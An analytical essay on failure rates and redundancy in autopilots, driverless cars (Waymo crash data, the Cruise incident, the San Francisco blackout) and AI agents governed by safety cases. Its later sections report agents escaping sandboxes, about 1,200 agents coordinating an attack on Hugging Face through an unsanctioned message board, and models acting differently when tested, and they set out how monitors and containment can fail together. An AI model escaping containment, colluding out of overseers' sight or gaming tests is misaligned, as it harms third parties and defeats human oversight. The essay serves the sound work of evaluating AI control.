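For a *p* of one in 1,000 and a ρ of 0.6, a committee of unlimited size would still be wrong about once in 30,000 cases, over 300 times the limit of one in ten million. The true rate may be even higher, because the normal distribution makes joint errors fall off quickly as errors become rarer. A single unusual lighting condition that causes every network to err would break that pattern, and tests on common errors would not reveal it.

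The designer could avoid the extrapolation only by measuring the joint errors directly, which takes about as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli pointed this out for ordinary programs.

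## How driverless cars and AI agents have been given authority

Nobody has shown that a trained network, or a vote among several, makes a dangerous mistake as rarely as a landing system must. Driverless cars nevertheless carry paying passengers through several American cities. Companies also let AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as web browsers and command lines, work for hours with nobody approving each step. In both cases a person may be unable to intervene in time, because a passenger in the back seat has no controls and an agent can issue commands faster than its user can read them.

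### Hardware that has to last until the car stops

SAE International classes a car as Level 4 if its system does all the driving within a set area and set conditions, and also handles its own failures. After a serious fault, the car has to bring itself to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, which usually means parking at the roadside or, if it can't, stopping in the lane.

To stop safely after a failure, the car still needs brakes, steering, electrical power and a computer. Waymo, the largest American operator, says in its safety reports that it duplicates all four. Either of two braking systems can stop the car. Two steering motors have separate controllers and power supplies, and a second computer runs all the time, ready to stop the car if the main one fails. The backup computer has an easier job than a landing system's spare channel because it doesn't have to complete the journey.

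The short exposure time helps as much as it does in a landing. Suppose that each braking system fails once in 1,000 hours, like the autopilot channels earlier, and that the car takes 30 seconds to stop after a fault. Either system can fail first, and the other then has to fail within those 30 seconds:

2/1,000 × 30/3,600,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

At 25 mph, that is about once in 1.5 billion miles. As before, this estimate holds only if the car detects the first fault immediately and no single fault disables both systems.

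Duplicate brakes don't help when the trained software fails to recognise a pedestrian. Every part is working, so there may be no fault to trigger a stop. American federal rules have not required companies to prove a failure rate for this software. Makers certify that their vehicles meet conventional equipment standards, and states such as California issue permits to operate. Waymo also wrote its own safety case. *Waymo Safety Methodology*, a compilation of material on the company's safety work, mentions a procedure for assessing how credible that case is. But when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, it had far too few miles for a statistical comparison with human drivers.

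### Crashes per million miles

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles for some comparisons with human drivers. The latest to appear in a peer-reviewed journal is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), written by Waymo employees. It covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel and sorts the crashes into eleven types, including collisions at intersections, collisions with cyclists and crashes involving only one vehicle. Its human benchmark comes from state records of miles driven and crashes reported to the police.

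The largest reduction was 96%, for injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections. None of the eleven crash types showed a statistically significant increase. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* also lists reductions of 92% for crashes with pedestrians, 82% for crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists, and 85% for serious injuries.

Minor crashes are hard to compare because Waymo has to report small bumps to the federal government, while human drivers often don't tell the police about them. To adjust for this, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. According to Carrier Management (2026), 22% met that standard. Sixty-four of those involved Waymo cars operating without a driver, over about 50 million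 miles. The human comparison covered 222 billion miles in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

Waymo's own, more recent figures show that it had passed 220 million driverless miles by March 2026. EVwire reports the company's claim that its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Waymo puts the difference at 45 crashes, which implies about three for its cars and 48 for human drivers.

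| Comparison | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Serious injury | 85% | About 45% to 98% |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Likely to be reported to police | 68% | About 59% to 75% |
| Waymo | Over 220 million | Serious injury or death | 94% | About 82% to 99% |

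(The last three intervals are rough estimates that allow only for chance variation in Waymo's crash count. For the serious injuries in the journal study, they assume about two crashes where human drivers would have had 13.)

The IIHS result depends on the judgement of the people who read the crash descriptions. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's crashes as reportable, the reduction would have been about 36%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the study, and that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways. If the human figures included freeways, this may have made Waymo look worse, because freeways probably carry more than 22% of the traffic and so have fewer crashes per mile than the streets Waymo used. Robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers their injury rate because there are fewer people to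 hurt.

Still, the evidence for a real reduction in injuries is good. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes, close to the 82% that Waymo now reports over about 30 times the distance. A study of liability insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, also found substantial reductions. But the benchmark is the average human driver, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat because the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep.

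### What 220 million miles can establish about deaths

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American traffic death rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At a rate of 1.3, human drivers would cause about 0.7 deaths over the 56.7 million miles of the journal study, and an equally dangerous system would have a 48% chance of covering that distance without a death. Over 220 million miles, the expected number of deaths rises to 2.9, and the chance of none falls to 6%.

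To show with 95% confidence that a system's death rate is below 1.3 per 100 million miles, it would have to drive without a death for:

3 ÷ (1.3 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 230 million miles

Waymo has driven about that far, and at least two people have died in crashes involving its cars, one in San Francisco in January 2025 and one in Tempe, Arizona, that September. Press reports attribute both crashes to other road users who ran into the Waymo. If deaths are counted regardless of blame, two deaths when human drivers would have had about three is no evidence of a difference either way. If these two are excluded because Waymo was not at fault, the human figure must also exclude deaths in crashes where the human driver was not at fault.

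Deaths have probably fallen along with serious injuries, but the injury data can't establish by how much. Showing that the death rate is one-fifth of the human rate would take about 1.15 billion miles without a death, or roughly another four and a half years at Waymo's early 2026 pace of 4 million miles a week. The national death rate may also be the wrong benchmark for city streets, because it includes rural roads and freeways. If the comparable human rate were 0.9 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 1.3, even showing that Waymo matched it would take about 330 million miles without a death.

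Counting crashes works better for driverless cars than it could for automatic landing because human drivers crash so often. At 25 mph, their rate of 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles is about one in three million hours, while aviation regulators allowed one catastrophic accident in ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. A car company can therefore hope to measure its cars' accident rate on the road, while an aircraft maker has to calculate the rate for its aircraft. But each software update may introduce a fault that earlier driving could not have revealed.

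### When stopping is the wrong thing to do

Stopping is much safer on a quiet street than on a freeway. Suppose a following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then slows by 15 ft per second every second. At 25 mph, that driver needs about 100 ft to avoid a stationary car. At 65 mph, the driver needs about 450 ft, which may be farther than they can see around a bend. A car can also lose power on a railway crossing or in a tunnel, where it should keep moving for as long as it can.

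The car can also make the wrong kind of stop. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, which is safe only if nobody is underneath. It dragged her about 20 ft. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

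An aircraft's go-around has the same limitation, because it depends on a clear path ahead and working engines. But aviation authorities specify where a go-around must be possible and test it there. A car on city streets can face far more situations, and it has to work out which one it is in, partly with the same sensors and software that may have caused the problem.

### A thousand cars and one power cut

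On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a person at the company to confirm its choice, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

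Some cars waited where they were with their hazard lights flashing, a few of them in the middle of intersections. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city and that the outage also affected the mobile phone networks. The company suspended service that evening and told its cars to pull over and park. Tow trucks removed Waymos for hours before service resumed on Sunday. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reports that at least one city official said the cars had got in the way of emergency vehicles.

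Staffing for normal demand can't cover an event like this. In an invented example, 1,000 cars each need a minute of help every two hours, which makes 500 minutes of work an hour, and 20 people can easily do it. If a power cut means every car needs help six times an hour, even though none has broken down, 6,000 requests arrive each hour. The same 20 people can answer only 1,200 of them, so the backlog grows by 4,800 an hour.

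Whether a driverless taxi can stop safely depends on how many other cars are stopping at the same time, because one stopped taxi is a nuisance but hundreds can block the roads that ambulances need. EASA's precautions against redundant parts of a landing system disengaging together address much the same problem. Crash statistics largely leave out the delays these stops cause, since a robotaxi can hold up a fire engine without a collision.

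Waymo responded with a fleet-wide software update that lets the cars cross such intersections "more decisively", as the company put it in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, and promised better emergency procedures. The update should reduce requests, but each request it removes is one fewer check by a person. This change is like widening a comparator's threshold to prevent nuisance disconnects, and Waymo needs evidence that the dropped checks seldom caught real mistakes.

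### What AI developers offer as a case

AI agents have no equivalent of the comparison between driverless cars' crash rates and those of human drivers. There is no agreed record of how often human office workers make errors such as deleting the wrong database, and an agent's next task may be unlike its last thousand. The main proposal is the safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers of the most capable models should be able to use one to explain why their systems are safe enough.

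OpenAI moved towards safety cases after a series of security incidents in 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores.) OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

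OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, which is meant to make the model unlikely to attempt anything harmful; containment, which limits what it can reach; and monitoring, which alerts people when something goes wrong. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to agents already in use, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

By November OpenAI had extended the approach. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has introduced safety cases, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use and again before public release. Several layers of protection are supposed to reduce dependence on any single one. This argument relies on redundancy, so each layer needs a failure rate, a way of measuring it, and an account of what it shares with the other layers, as a regulator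 would require of an autopilot channel.

### Alignment training

For alignment training, the failure rate is how often the model tries to do something it shouldn't. A landing is a natural unit for measuring a failure rate, but an agent's task is less so because it can take a minute or a week. The number of tasks also matters. If agents carry out ten million tasks a day and one in 100,000 includes a serious unauthorised action, there will be 100 such actions a day.

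OpenAI measures alignment with fixed tests, observations of models in use, and other AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that these are proxies, because nobody can put a model in every possible situation. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In one study, models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what most people would fear. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in use.

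Such tests can therefore help a developer decide which of two models is safer. They are much less useful for estimating how often either model will misbehave, and a safety case needs that estimate. The developer can't simply apply a correction, because tests that overestimate misbehavior in one model could underestimate it in the next.

### Containment

Containment is the most conventional of the three. OpenAI runs models in restricted environments called sandboxes, puts those inside virtual machines, and cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. It tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to get out. The test is demanding, but like a search for shared causes of failure on an aircraft, it finds weaknesses without measuring how often failures would occur.

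The rate wouldn't stay constant anyway, because a barrier that held one model may not hold a more capable one. A radio altimeter, by contrast, doesn't become less reliable when the autopilot improves. In September 2026 a model in training reached the live internet through a mistake in the network's address settings. If thousands of sandboxes have the same settings, a single mistake in those settings opens all of them.

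Copies of a model in separate sandboxes shouldn't count as separate channels either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents used the board, all in separate sandboxes, according to Greenblatt's summary, which has the same title (2026). Even if the copies had been unable to communicate, they would have had the same weights, and therefore many of the same faults.

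### Monitoring

OpenAI's monitoring begins with classifiers that examine the model's internal activity at each token, or fragment of text, that it produces. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and check what it did with its tools. The aim is to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

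An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions in that hour. Whether this is too many depends on the harm. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring. The alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been ample time to intervene, but an agent can delete a company's files in a few seconds. OpenAI's guidelines therefore also recommend a system that can pause a run automatically, which brings back the problem of nuisance disconnects. If a run produces a trillion tokens a day and the classifiers raise one false alarm per billion tokens, something has to sort through 1,000 false alarms a day.

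The replay is weak evidence of the miss rate, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring after learning about that incident. The September escape is a better test. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Even if both count as fair tests, two detections out of two are compatible with a monitor that misses more than three-quarters of incidents. The runway monitor in the earlier example needed about 30,000 detections without a miss.

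Monitoring depends partly on the model's written reasoning, so it isn't fully independent of alignment training. If training changes what the model writes, the behaviour and the evidence about it can change together. OpenAI recommends hiding that reasoning from the automated graders that score the model, so that training doesn't distort it. Records of network traffic and file changes are a more independent check because the model doesn't write them, just as a satellite receiver is a more independent check on a camera than a second camera is.

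### One cause for three failures

If each layer failed once in 100 cases, independently of the others, all three would fail together in:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

If alignment fails one time in 100, and one in ten of those failures has a cause that also defeats containment and monitoring, then all three fail together at least one time in 1,000.

The model's capability is an obvious candidate for such a cause. A more capable model is better at recognising tests and finding gaps in a sandbox. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's findings that it may also be harder to monitor. Evidence about all three layers can therefore become outdated as soon as a developer trains a more capable model.

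The layers also aren't all at full strength at the same time, whereas a triplex autopilot has three working channels when it needs them. OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of the model's alignment. Once the model is in use, it needs access to the internet and to people's files, so OpenAI has to loosen containment and rely more on alignment.

### Whether to demand a number

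People who want quantified safety cases can point to the Air Registration Board's target of one fatal accident in ten million landings, which affected designs though nobody could test it directly. A similar demand might improve AI systems before the evidence is complete. David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

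*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows what a quantified argument might contain. In debate, AI systems argue about an answer and people judge the argument, which is supposed to make honest answers the winning strategy. The developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has come close to the point where no debater could do better by changing strategy.
- At that point, the system is wrong in no more than a small, stated fraction of cases.
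- Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit, ε, while the system is in use.
- An error rate of ε can't lead to an unacceptable outcome.

The argument depends mostly on the last claim. That claim is plausible for an agent that summarises research papers, because one bad summary seldom does much harm. It fails for an agent that can cause a disaster with a single command, unless ε is small enough to make that command extremely improbable. Nobody knows how to verify the first claim for a large model. The sketch is therefore useful mainly for showing what a developer would have to prove.

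Failure rates for general AI agents are hard to define as well as to measure. An automatic landing follows a known path, with winds and weights that engineers can draw from known distributions, and it has a defined way out at every height. A general agent's tasks come from whoever is using it, so there is no fixed population of cases to which "one in ten million" could refer. It also has no such defined way out, and stopping it halfway through a bank's data transfer may do more damage than letting it finish. Someone could still multiply three guesses and get one in a billion, but that figure would look like a landing system's without having component records or test flights to support it.

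Developers don't even agree on the measurement that would determine when a new case is due. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a capability threshold. They favour a threshold based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and that outsiders can't verify those OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open who would enforce it.

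The objection is strong against a single failure rate for a general agent, but it doesn't rule out numbers for narrower uses. An agent that matches invoices to orders, can't pay more than $500 and leaves doubtful cases to a person has a bounded task and a safe state. Its operator can count its mistakes over 100,000 invoices, and the payment limit caps the loss from each mistake. A training run also has a safe state if its cluster really is cut off from the internet. Pausing the run wastes computer time but leaves nobody with a half-finished job, much as a fail-passive autopilot can disconnect safely at altitude. Pausing can't retrieve anything that has already escaped, so the developer would still have to measure how often containment fails and how quickly the monitor detects a failure.

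A regulator could reasonably demand numbers for those uses now. For general agents, it could require the parts of a safety case that don't depend on a total, which are the stated limits of use, the faults that tests can't reveal, and the causes that could defeat every layer. The regulator would also need the power to refuse approval. OpenAI's own staff currently review its safety cases, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. The British government's AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, but that the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.
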